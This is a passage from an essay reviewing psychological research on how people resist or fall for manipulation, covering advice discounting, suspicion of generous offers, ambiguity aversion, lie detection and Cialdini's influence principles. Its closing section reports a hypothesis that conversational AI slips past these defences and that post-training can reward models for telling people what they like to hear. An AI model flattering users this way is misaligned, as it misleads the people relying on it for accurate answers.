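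People might also discount advice because they overrate their own ability. Trouche and colleagues found that more accurate participants did not discount advice more, but this evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought they were. They cite earlier work by Soll and Mannes, who did ask and found that people overrated themselves, but that this did not fully explain the discounting.

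Trouche and colleagues conclude that none of these mechanisms is enough to explain the habit, and propose vigilant conservatism, an evolved tendency to discount what others say unless there is some reason to trust it. This proposal concerns the habit's purpose, which several mechanisms could serve. They argue that our eyes and ears evolved to inform us, whereas other people have their own interests. Experiments have found that expertise and good arguments can both overcome this default.

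The data mostly count against alternative explanations, but they do not show that discounting advice protects anyone. None of the four experiments included an adviser with a reason to mislead, so none could test whether discounting advice reduces people's losses to such an adviser. The results would be the same if people simply favored whatever is their own. Trouche and colleagues say that testing their theory's specific predictions will take more data. The most relevant evidence comes from other studies, such as Watson and Morgan's finding that advice had less influence when the adviser was a competitor. Their theory also gets some support from research on how people revise probabilities in light of new information. People show no consistent bias toward their old beliefs in these tasks, and sometimes give the new information too much weight. That would make sense if people especially discount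 what others say, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

The experiments also show a weakness in the habit as a defence. When the researchers told people that a planted number was their own estimate, people defended it against the estimate they had actually made. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who had not yet formed an opinion used other people's estimates in a largely unbiased way. The habit therefore protects a listener's first opinion, wherever it came from, so a manipulator who speaks first may benefit.

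### Refusing offers that are too good

Discounting advice only reduces its influence, but people sometimes reject an offer outright when they would have accepted a worse one. Vonasch and colleagues ran ten studies with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In the first, the cookie study, 41.4% took a free cookie, but only 22.9% took one that came with two dollars. (The lower figures given earlier are for people who ate it.) In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a person or a robot made the offer, in person or on a screen, and adding money again made people less likely to accept.

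The wage studies show in more detail how people respond to offers that seem too good. Participants imagined being construction workers who usually earned $15 an hour, and rated how willing they were to take a job from −10 to 10. Willingness rose as the pay increased to $35 an hour, then fell. The average rating was 4.09 at the normal wage and 0.58 at $960 an hour. Participants thought the advertisement might contain a typing error, or that the job was in a war zone or illegal. In Iran, interest in a cleaning job was highest at twice the normal wage, and was lower at twenty times the normal wage than at the normal wage itself.

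Vonasch and colleagues attribute this to phantom costs, which they think people infer when they expect the other party to be self-interested, the offer does not fit that expectation, and nothing else explains it. Another obvious explanation is that payment spoils the pleasure of doing something for its own sake, as when rewards make a hobby feel like work. To compare the two explanations, the researchers asked people why they would accept or refuse an ice cream sandwich from a stranger, with or without $100. With the money, 71% mentioned some risk, compared with 46% without it. They worried about poison and dirt, and did not say that the money made the ice cream less appealing.

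The strongest evidence that people are making an inference comes from studies that tell them why an offer is so generous. In one study, a woman in a park recommends a path with a nice view. In some versions she offers $20 to anyone who takes it, and in some of those she explains that she is on a game show and will win if people walk that way. In another, people choose among flights in Indonesia, and some of them read in a guidebook that the cheapest airline has small, uncomfortable seats.

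| Offer | Ordinary | Very generous, unexplained | Very generous, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking the path (−3 to 3) | 1.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Taking the cheapest flight (−10 to 10) | 5.26 | −1.07 | 1.44 |

The explanation restored about 60% of the lost willingness for the path and 40% for the flight. Someone who just disliked being paid by strangers should dislike it with or without a game show. The flight is stronger evidence because its explanation, uncomfortable seats, makes the offer worse. But the seats also explain why the flight costs $15, so the traveller has less reason to suspect that the planes crash.

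Bayes' rule gives the same result. In the earlier cookie example, 4.8% of the paid offers were traps, assuming that only one harmless stranger in a hundred would add money. If the stranger is in a situation where half of all harmless people would add money, the share of traps falls to 0.1%. This calculation holds only if the explanation is true. A robber with an accomplice down the path could also claim to be on a game show, and if robbers tell that story as readily as they offer money, it should reassure nobody. Yet it considerably reassured participants, who had heard it only from the woman herself.

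A manipulator may therefore be able to get past this defence easily by giving a reason for the offer. Young (2024), in *Overly good deals put us off*, an article for the British Psychological Society, points out that false explanations could get people to accept suspicious deals. Vonasch and colleagues suggest that shops already benefit from giving a reason when they call a discount a Black Friday sale.

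A larger difficulty is that people can suspect an offer and accept it anyway. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), 855 Americans imagined buying a used car worth about $30,000. A person or a robot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. The low price made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the seller's manager, and this suspicion reduced their willingness to buy. But the appeal of the low price outweighed the suspicion, and the odds of buying were 2.4 times as high at $5,000 as at $29,900.

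The buyers may still have been reasoning well. By the acceptance rule, someone who could gain $25,000 from an honest sale and lose $5,000 on a worthless car should buy unless the chance of a worthless car is above 83%. The loss seems limited to the price. In the studies where extra money put people off, they imagined losses with no such limit, such as poisoning, kidnapping and plane crashes. That may be why suspicious people refused those offers but still bought the car. It also suggests that a swindler benefits from making the possible loss look small. A buyer who hands over bank details along with the $5,000 has misjudged L, and being suspicious about the car won't correct that mistake.

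Participants seem to think about motives. They were more suspicious of the $5,000 price when it came from a human seller, whom they considered much more self-interested than the robot. In a newer study by Lebrun and colleagues, which used a parking space instead of the car, an unexplained $10 led people to attribute more of a mind to whoever was offering it. In one of the studies by Vonasch and colleagues, generally distrustful people inferred more hidden drawbacks from a $22 wage than from a $15 one, while trusting people showed no clear difference.

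None of these studies measured protection directly, because none of the offers was a scam. Young also notes that most of them asked people what they would do in imaginary and sometimes extreme situations. Vonasch and colleagues say that inferring phantom costs can keep people from falling for scams, but they leave testing this to future research. They also expect greedy or desperate people to focus on the money and overlook the hidden costs, which would leave the people swindlers most like to approach with the weakest defence.

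### Avoiding unknown odds

A stranger's generosity is suspicious because the stranger may know something you don't. The same thought could explain a puzzle about gambling that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red and yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and you win 10 if its colour matches your bet. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, yet many of them would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".

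No set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring black to red implies that black is more likely than red. Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" implies that red is more likely than black, since yellow wins either way. Both preferred bets have known odds, 40 in 120 and 80 in 120. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

Suppose that an opponent who has to pay your winnings fills the urn after hearing your bet. The opponent will use 80 yellow balls and no red ones if you bet on red, and 80 red ones if you bet on "black or yellow". The table shows what each bet is worth on average. The first column of values assumes that nobody interferes and that red and yellow are equally likely, and the last assumes a one in ten chance that such an opponent filled the urn.

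| Bet | Nobody interferes | Opponent fills the urn | One chance in ten of an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 3.33 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.33 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The bets within each pair are worth the same if there is no opponent. If there is even a small chance of an opponent, the two popular choices are both correct, and they no longer contradict each other because the contents of the urn depend on the bet.

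This defence is harder to sustain for another version of the puzzle, in which one urn holds equal numbers of two colours and the other holds an unknown mixture. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) point out in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. But the people who answered Ellsberg's questions could bet on either colour, and anyone who can do that can protect themselves against a rigged urn by tossing a coin to choose the colour. If a share r of the balls is red and the rest are green, the bet wins with probability ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r), which is ½ whatever r is. As long as nobody can change the urn after the toss, the unknown urn is as good as the known one, even if an enemy filled it.

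Some economists nevertheless regard the popular choices as rational and have built theories of decision-making around them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue against this view in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, two leading theorists of ambiguity, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analysed. They then show what happens when someone with Ellsberg's preferences makes a series of decisions.

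In their main example, you may first pay 3 for the right to win 10 if the ball is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow. If it is not, you choose between betting on black and betting on red. By then you can't recover any money you paid, and it has no bearing on whether the ball is black or red. But the plan "don't pay, then choose black" amounts to a bet on black, and "pay, then choose red" amounts to a bet on "red or yellow" with 3 taken off every result. So if taking off 3 doesn't change your preferences and you stick to your plans, you will bet on black if you have not paid and on red if you have. You will then be letting an irrelevant past expense decide your bet, which economics teachers warn students not to do.

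You could avoid this by dropping the plan and choosing black in both cases. But then, having paid, you end up with "black or yellow", which you like less than "red or yellow". If you foresee this, you would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, even though the information is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most people who saw these consequences would be embarrassed by the choices that led to them.

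They think avoiding unknown odds serves people well outside the laboratory, however, because people who offer bets there often know more than the people they offer them to, or can influence the result. This is true of horse races, used cars and many investments. People then apply the same rule to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this account, ambiguity aversion is a mistake in the experiment, and theorists are wrong to treat it as a matter of taste.

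If this account is right, people should be more averse to unknown odds when someone can exploit them. Li and colleagues tested something close to this with a trust game, in which a player can take a safe payment or rely on a second player who may share a larger sum or act selfishly. They compared uncertainty about nature, uncertainty about what other people would do when no betrayal was possible, and uncertainty about betrayal. The possibility of betrayal made people less sensitive to the odds but not more averse, so they treated trustworthy and untrustworthy partners more alike than they should have. On the two measures introduced earlier, this looks more like lower discernment, which does not protect people, than a higher bar.

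Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite in their support an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which about 80% of participants avoided unknown odds. Halevy also tested whether participants could handle a chance within a chance, such as a lottery whose prize is a ticket for another lottery. Of those who combined the probabilities correctly, 96% did not mind unknown odds, while 95% of the others avoided them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein infer that cleverer people are better at recognising when a rule of thumb does not apply. But perhaps people who find such calculations hard just dislike bets that require them, in which case they are not avoiding unknown odds to guard against an opponent.

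People may also use the rule in the wrong places. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who suggests that investors are too cautious when the other side is as ignorant as they are, and not cautious enough when the other side is likely to know more. He advises people to compare their knowledge with the other side's when nobody can easily assess the odds. People who simply avoid unknown odds don't make this comparison.

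### Refusing to follow an argument

People who argue well can also have an advantage over their listeners. The usual norm is that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however odd or unwelcome. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that most people are right to ignore this norm most of the time.

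Alexander's evidence is a personal story. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the solar system, and found him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, until the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric authors, who also seemed to have proved their theories, even though the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, meaning that a person gives up on evaluating arguments after repeatedly failing at it.

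He also gives a short justification from Bayes' rule. If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing tells you nothing. Suppose you give a strange theory a 1% chance of being true, and a true theory's argument would certainly convince you. Let f be the chance that a false theory's argument would convince you too. After you hear a convincing argument, the chance that the theory is true is

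0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × f)

With f = 1, this is still 1%. With f = 1/3, it is 0.01/0.34, or about 3%. With f = 1/100, it is about 50%. A person who can tell good arguments from bad only slightly better than chance should therefore raise their estimate, but only slightly. Alexander goes further and says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. That would be reasonable only if he was already certain it was wrong, or if he couldn't tell good arguments from bad at all and had put the chance at practically zero to begin with.

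Alexander's case is stronger against an opponent, who can choose which arguments you hear. Suppose that each false argument has a one in three chance of convincing you, and that a persuader tests five of them on people like you and keeps one that works. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. With f = 0.87, the theory's chance of being true rises only from 1% to 1.15%. You would be right to give some weight to an argument you came across by accident, and almost none to the same argument from a professional persuader.

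In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several readers reply that people should learn to judge arguments better, which would lower f in the formula. One adds that failing to find a flaw in an argument is different from understanding it, and that someone who accepts everything they cannot refute is easy to manipulate. Another observes that people known to be persuadable attract unsavoury characters. This is the opposite of a swindler giving up when too few people accept, and it means f is likely to be higher for people who are willing to listen.

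The philosopher Jeremy Fantl reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, being open-minded toward an argument means being willing to lose confidence if you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and cannot locate a mistake. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. You can sometimes know that an argument is misleading even though you cannot find anything wrong with it.
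2. If you know this, you should not be willing to lose confidence because of the argument.
3. So you should sometimes not be open-minded toward it.

People can be right to keep a belief even when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Few people can say exactly what is wrong with a clever proof that 1 equals 0, or how a magician produced a rabbit from an empty hat, but they are still right to believe that 1 is not 0 and that the rabbit did not come from nowhere. Fantl argues that the same can be true in politics, religion and science. Failing to find a mistake in an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound if you would probably have missed the mistake anyway, as someone who knows no statistics probably would in a statistical argument for telepathy. Being an amateur can therefore protect what you know, provided that you are able to judge your own grounds for believing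 it.

Fantl also thinks it is often wrong to debate such an argument with a closed mind, because this tends to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective. He therefore thinks that in many cases people should not engage with it at all.

Unlike Alexander's reader, who does not know who is right and falls back on the experts, Fantl's reader already knows the answer. But someone who is wrong can feel just as sure. A patient who is convinced that a quack's remedy works, and who knows little about clinical trials, could use Fantl's second step to dismiss every trial with contrary results. Fantl can reply that the principle does not apply because this patient does not know that the remedy works. This is correct, but it does not help the patient, who cannot tell knowing from feeling sure. People who try to follow the principle therefore protect their false beliefs as well as their true ones.

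Alexander acknowledges a related drawback of the habit. People who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, he writes, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. What sounds strange also depends on where a person grew up, and saying that astrology does not work sounds strange in some circles. Fantl opens his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who accepted that open-mindedness has limits in theory but thought there was almost always too little of it in practice.

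Alexander and Fantl also describe ways to reduce what people lose by refusing good arguments. Alexander admires medicine's practice of waiting for repeated trials, and for organisations to review them all, before accepting an exciting new study. Fantl says that academic writers should present their opponents' case fully, partly because readers then learn enough to judge the writer's own argument and can no longer dismiss it as beyond them. People who have time can also look into a conclusion before acting on it. A 3% chance that a conclusion is true is seldom enough to justify staking one's savings on it, but it may well justify an afternoon of checking if the conclusion is important.

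### Nature and opponents

An opponent can choose a number, a price, the odds or an argument for its effect on you, and each of the four habits reduces that effect. The habits are mistakes when nobody has chosen what you see, as with a thermometer reading, a low crop price after a good harvest, the odds on an urn that a machine filled at random, or an argument you thought of yourself.

If these habits exist to protect people from manipulation, they should weaken when no opponent is present. Suspicion of generous offers fits this prediction best, since it falls when there is an innocent explanation or when the offer comes from a robot. The evidence on advice is mixed. People discount advice more when it comes from a competitor, but they also heavily discount advice from an anonymous stranger with nothing to gain. Aversion to unknown odds fits poorly, because it appears with urns that nobody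 controls and did not increase when betrayal became possible. The evidence on refusing to follow arguments consists of Alexander's story and Fantl's reasoning, with no comparable experiment.

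## The view that people trust by default and that manipulators use their shortcuts

Many psychologists and philosophers think Mercier and Sperber overrate people's defences. Some argue that people mostly believe what they hear and are bad at noticing lies. Others argue that salesmen and swindlers know the shortcuts people use to decide whom to follow, and deliberately trigger them. These claims need separate evidence, because trusting by default can be quite safe where few people want to exploit that trust.

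### Spotting lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, some volunteers tell the truth and others lie, and strangers with no training or equipment say which is which. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 54%. They correctly judged 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

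In other words, the judges accepted 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. On the measures introduced earlier, that gives a c of about −0.18 and a d' of about 0.20, compared with a d' of 1.68 for the even-handed listener in the earlier table. The judges leaned toward belief and could barely tell truths from lies. Bond and DePaulo warn against treating the ability as nil. Accuracy varies so little between judges that, relative to that variation, the gap between 54% and chance is about average for an effect in social psychology. But so slight an ability would be little use to someone deciding whether to trust a stranger.

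The results are poor partly because liars give few signs. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* (2013) cites a review of 46 studies of whether liars avoid eye contact. Five found that liars look away more, six found that truth-tellers do, and 35 found no relationship. Yet in a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. People also judge by general impressions. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, judgements that someone was lying correlated strongly with the impression that the speaker was incompetent.

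Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains such findings with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspect a lie. This presumption makes conversation efficient and is usually correct, because most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people vulnerable to an occasional deceiver.

Trusting by default also works better in ordinary life than in the laboratory. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time. Bond and DePaulo's participants correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so someone with the same accuracy would be right only about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). However, believing everything can still be dangerous, because one trap can do more harm than many honest offers do good.

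Levine thinks accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are such bad liars that almost anyone can catch them, while the rest are undetectable. Suppose 8% of speakers give themselves away and the judges guess about everyone else. Their accuracy will be 8% + ½ × 92%, or 54%. Michaelian points to findings that fit this account: training and police experience barely improve accuracy, and judges differ much less in their ability to spot lies than speakers do in how honest they seem. If Levine is right, a listener is unlikely to catch a practised swindler by watching his face.

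Becoming more suspicious doesn't seem to help much. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes large replication studies in which people who trusted others more were readier to believe statements, but no better or worse at telling true from false. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that making people distrustful even lowered their accuracy. The suggested explanation is that distrust leads people to rely more deliberately on mistaken ideas about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds this implausible because most of the signs people commonly look for have nothing to do with lying, so using them should lower accuracy to chance, not below it.

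Defenders of vigilance can accept nearly all of this, since the important skill for Sperber and colleagues is adjusting trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. The experiments gave judges little chance to use that skill. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, and the remaining judges encountered the speaker only briefly. They could not ask other people or wait to see whether the story proved true.

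People do make some use of such information when they have it. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants read statements about sexual harassment. Most believed the statements when they knew nothing else about the case. Information suggesting that the speaker had a motive to lie made them more doubtful, except when the statement was high quality. Levine also accepts that careful thought improves accuracy when a message's content includes real clues.

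Michaelian doesn't think this rescues the theory. He cites research on close relationships that contradicts the idea that people are much better at detecting lies from those they know. He also notes that in the experiments with children, the researchers either told the child that a puppet was mean or unreliable, or let the child find out. This shows that children can act on a warning, but not that they would notice a liar without one. The same is true of the adults who read about a motive. The reply shows that the 54% figure does not measure vigilance as Sperber and colleagues define it, but we still need evidence that people find out about motives for themselves.

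### Believing first and checking later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a stronger claim than Levine's, about how the mind handles any statement. He contrasted two philosophers' views. Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza held that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people before that step should leave them believing falsehoods, but should not make them doubt truths.

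Gilbert and two colleagues tested this in 1990 with invented vocabulary. Participants read statements such as "a monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone then sounded and they had to press a button, which interrupted their thinking. Interruption hardly affected how often they later identified true statements correctly (58% with it, 55% without), but it reduced their accuracy on false statements from 55% to 35%.

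In a 1993 experiment, participants read crime reports in which false details appeared in red. Those who could concentrate recommended about seven years in prison when the false details made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound less serious. Those who also had to watch for certain digits recommended about eleven and six years in the same two cases. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, stress that the distracted readers used details marked as false as reasons for a decision, as well as misremembering the labels.

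Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) argued that the false statements in the vocabulary experiment gave people little to remember, because learning that a monishna is not a star tells you almost nothing. Other false statements are more informative. For example, learning that a man does not own a television tells you more about him than learning that he does. The researchers interrupted people in the same way and found that it damaged memory for falsehood only when knowing that a statement was false told people little. This suggests that people can understand a claim without believing it, and that Gilbert's participants may have failed to store corrections that were no use to them.

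Porot and Mandelbaum still favour Spinoza's view. A similar criticism of it is that people guess "true" when they are unsure. They reply that the critics usually rely on studies without a distracting task, but this does not answer the 2005 experiment, which included the interruption. Their better point is that a habit of guessing "true" is hardly preferable to gullibility. A swindler benefits whether the victim believed him automatically or forgot the reason for doubting him.

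They also cite research showing that people rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, even if they know it is false. Repetition can raise ratings even for "The Earth is a perfect square". A higher rating may still be low, so these results don't show that people come to believe the claim. It is more telling that fact-check labels saying "true" or "false" work better when people see them after a headline than when they see both at once. Porot and Mandelbaum think this is because a startling headline takes up the attention needed to reject it.

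Unlike Gilbert's critics, they think easy belief and vigilance are compatible. On their account, people effortlessly accept whatever they understand. A separate process can then reject a claim after checking its source and plausibility, but this takes attention. They suggest that acceptance is the older process. Animals form beliefs about food and predators from what they see, which is seldom misleading, and checking became important only when our ancestors began to communicate in complicated ways.

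If Porot and Mandelbaum are right, tired or distracted people should be easier to persuade, whereas Mercier expects them to be harder to persuade. Gilbert's results support Porot and Mandelbaum for statements people have no prior opinion about. People may still check plausibility quickly when a claim clashes with something they know.

Porot and Mandelbaum add that people start checking mainly when they expect someone to attack their beliefs. A religious person having dinner with an atheist will examine every remark the atheist makes, but may examine nothing a friend says about investments. If they are right, people are vigilant in political arguments, where few stand to lose money, and relaxed with a manipulator who agrees with them.

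### Honest speakers

Michaelian thinks communication is worthwhile even if listeners are easy to fool, because most speakers are honest. He accepts that people look out for deception, which he calls bare vigilance, but denies that they often succeed in detecting it, which he calls effective vigilance. The evolutionary argument for vigilance depends on the second kind, because looking out for deception doesn't protect listeners if they never detect it.

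Screening statements for lies adds little when the listener is bad at it. Suppose 5% of statements are lies. A listener who believes everything ends up with 95% true beliefs. A listener as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges accepts 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so about 95.6% of the resulting beliefs are true, but this listener also rejects 39% of all true statements. A third listener, who trusts everyone except the one liar in ten who is obviously lying, keeps every truth and still reaches about 95.5%.

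Michaelian thinks people are like the third listener. They trust by default, and start to examine a speaker deliberately when he does something strange, such as becoming extremely nervous. Constant monitoring would take effort, often give offence, and gain them very little.

He then has to explain why people don't lie more often, given that they would usually get away with it. His three reasons are that liars who are found out lose the trust of others, that most people have learned to feel bad about lying, and that lying takes mental effort. He emphasizes the effort most, because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent, hold back the truth and watch how the listener is taking it. In support, he cites findings that lies become easier to detect when the liar has another demanding task to do.

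Sperber and colleagues also say that speakers are honest partly because others check. The disagreement is partly over the word "vigilance", which Michaelian uses only for detecting lies as they are told. He agrees that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or a third person, and that this deters liars. A defender of Sperber and colleagues could reasonably call that vigilance too. The two sides still disagree about whether listeners can protect themselves before they act on a lie.

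This matters more for manipulation than how reliable communication is overall. Honest speakers keep the average high, but that doesn't protect someone who is talking to a swindler. Effort, shame and the risk of being caught also restrain a professional less than they restrain most people, because he has rehearsed the story, may feel no shame, and will be gone before anyone finds out. Michaelian mentions in a footnote that trusting by default may have suited small groups, where lies soon came to light, and may no longer suit people who deal with many strangers only once.

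### Watching for status

In *An Idle and Most False Imposition* (2023), Shieber agrees that people watch one another closely, but argues that they are watching for social status. He reconstructs the case for epistemic vigilance as the argument that vigilance must have a purpose and that this purpose can only be to track truth. He rejects the second claim because, if people are bad at judging honesty and competence, helping them do so cannot be why natural selection preserved their vigilance.

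He supports this with studies of faces. When people judged from photographs alone which of two politicians looked more competent, their choices predicted election results, and even children's choices matched the results more than 70% of the time. Since a face reveals little about competence, he concludes that voters judge competence badly. People judge status much better. In one experiment, people looked at photographs of pairs of employees and said who ranked higher. Their answers correlated with the actual ranks at 0.71 when they saw both employees together and at 0.60 when they saw one at a time. Even monkeys will give up a reward to look at pictures of higher-ranking monkeys.

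Shieber calls this Machiavellian vigilance. It would explain why people who can see that a stranger is important often can't see that he is lying. But the evidence compares different tasks. Nobody would expect a photograph to show whether a person is lying, and voters who know a candidate mainly from posters may judge their own colleagues' competence well. The theory also doesn't easily explain the credit card experiment by Oktar and colleagues, in which a larger commission made people trust the same adviser less without lowering the adviser's status. People probably track both status and motives, and find status easier to see.

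Shieber illustrates his theory with Herman Melville's novel *The Confidence-Man*. A barber on a river steamboat hangs up a sign saying "No trust" and refuses to give credit. A swindler keeps telling him that the sign is an insult to mankind, without trying to prove that he will pay. The barber gives up a sound rule to avoid seeming unkind. He takes down the sign, shaves the swindler on credit and watches him leave without paying.

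### Shortcuts that others can set off

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini did the best-known study of such techniques. For his book *Influence* (1984), he trained with salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to learn their methods, and concluded that most of these depend on a few principles that people follow for good reasons. He originally listed six principles and later added a seventh, unity.

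| Principle | Why following it usually helps | How someone can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Experts tend to know more | Borrow a title or a uniform |
| Social proof | Popular choices are often good ones | Buy reviews, or plant customers in a crowd |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours keeps people cooperating | Give a small gift, then ask for a large favour |
| Commitment and consistency | Keeping to decisions saves time and makes people reliable | Get a small promise, then raise the request |
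| Liking | Friends usually mean well | Flatter, or invent a shared interest |
| Scarcity | Good things tend to run out | Announce a false deadline |
| Unity | Relatives and fellow members share interests | Claim to belong to the same group |

Each principle is a heuristic based on a single piece of information. Cialdini compares people who follow them to a turkey hen, which looks after anything that cheeps like a chick. This rule works well as long as nobody fakes the sound. The hen will attack a stuffed polecat, but she will shelter it under her body if it plays a recording of cheeping.

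An experiment on nurses by Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) shows how strongly the principle of authority can influence people. A man telephoned nurses on 22 hospital wards, claiming to be a doctor they had never met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label on the bottle gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. All but one of the 22 nurses prepared the dose, which was in fact harmless, and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

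Obeying doctors is a good rule for nurses, who would do harm if they argued over every prescription. But the caller needed only a title and a confident voice to get the nurses to follow it, and they overlooked a warning printed on the bottle. The gap between their behavior and their colleagues' predictions also suggests that people underestimate how easily the rule can mislead them.

But when Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with an overdose of Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were prepared to give it. Mercier would expect this, because these nurses could compare the order with what they knew. The result suggests that manipulators do best with people who are alone and dealing with something unfamiliar.

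### The attraction of free things

Shops give things away because it works, sometimes better than it should, even though people who turn down two dollars offered with a cookie seem well protected against bait. In *Zero as a Special Price*, Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007) sold chocolates from a stand at a university. Passers-by could buy one fine Lindt truffle or one ordinary Hershey's Kiss. The truffle cost 15 cents and the Kiss one cent at some times, and at others both prices were one cent lower, which made the Kiss free.

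| | Took the truffle | Took the Kiss | Took neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truffle 15 cents, Kiss 1 cent | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Truffle 14 cents, Kiss free | 19% | 42% | 39% |

The truffle cost 14 cents more in both cases. Anyone who thought it was worth the difference at the first pair of prices should have thought so at the second, and the truffle itself had become cheaper, so its sales should not have fallen. They fell by almost half. Shampanier and colleagues attribute this to the pleasure people feel at getting something for nothing. The effect is weaker when people evaluate the options more analytically.

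This finding conflicts less with phantom costs than it seems to. In the cookie study, the added payment put people off. Zero is a familiar price with familiar explanations, such as a promotion, whereas hardly anyone pays people to eat. A wrapped chocolate from a well-known brand also involves little risk. Even so, *The Zero Price Effect(s)*, a seminar abstract, reports that a price of zero increases demand but also makes an offer seem less trustworthy, which may be why many people in such experiments take nothing.

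Fan, Cai and Bodenhausen (2022), in *The boomerang effect of zero pricing*, offer a more exact way to reconcile the findings. They suggest that a free offer pleases people but also makes them look for drawbacks, such as time, travel or risk. Someone asked to pay two dollars considers whether the product is worth that much, while someone offered it for free wonders what the catch is. If the drawbacks are small, the pleasure outweighs them.

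They first looked at 3,502 short tutoring classes that a Chinese company offered free or at a discount. Online classes filled the largest share of their places when they were free, but classes that pupils had to travel to filled the largest share at a low price. The company chose the prices, so other differences between the classes might explain this. An experiment with 205 students at an American university avoided that problem. Students rated their interest in a first class on managing stress, held either online or on another campus about 40 minutes away.

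| Class | Interest when free (1 to 7) | Interest at $2 (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 3.49 | 2.94 |
| On the other campus | 2.50 | 3.12 |

Students who could attend the distant class for free wrote down more worries about time than those who would pay two dollars, but not more worries about the quality of the class. So they were noticing a real drawback, while people in the phantom cost studies were imagining a hidden one. In both cases, a generous price seems to have prompted people to look for a drawback.

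In another experiment, Fan and colleagues asked some participants to keep an 11-digit number in mind while they considered a class held far away. These participants found the class more attractive when it was free than when it had a low price. Being wary of a free offer therefore takes attention, as Porot and Mandelbaum say rejection does, and busy people still feel the offer's appeal but are less cautious about it. A seller could exploit this by making an offer free, hiding its drawbacks and hurrying the customer. Fan and colleagues also cite research in which people more readily accepted "free" offers that required a survey or personal details than offers that cost money.

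### Conversations with machines

Whatever defences people have, they developed them for dealing with other people. Maynard (2026) hypothesises in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that these defences may not work on conversational AI, but no experiment has tested this directly.

The hypothesis concerns what he calls honest non-signals. A language model really does write fluently, respond to each question and have no personal stake in the answer, so it is not faking these qualities. In a person, they would be evidence of knowledge or goodwill, because people usually need knowledge to speak clearly about a difficult subject and goodwill to pay close attention to someone's problem. A model can do both with almost no effort.

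Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who know a subject speak about it fluently, as do 20% of those who don't. If you think a speaker is equally likely to be knowledgeable or ignorant, a fluent answer should raise your estimate that they know the subject from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a model is fluent 99% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. Its fluency is no evidence that the answer is right, so your estimate should stay at 50%. Someone who applies the human figures to the model will trust it far too much, although the same reasoning works well with people.

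People already discount many signals that are easy to produce, such as a shop's claim to be the best in town. Maynard thinks they do so because everyone knows that such claims are easy to make, and because the shop obviously wants their money. Neither clue is visible in a model's answer, even though the company behind the model may have a lot to gain. He adds that people may also leave the checking to a model by asking it whether an argument is good or a source is reliable. Post-training can make this worse by rewarding models for telling people what they like to hear.

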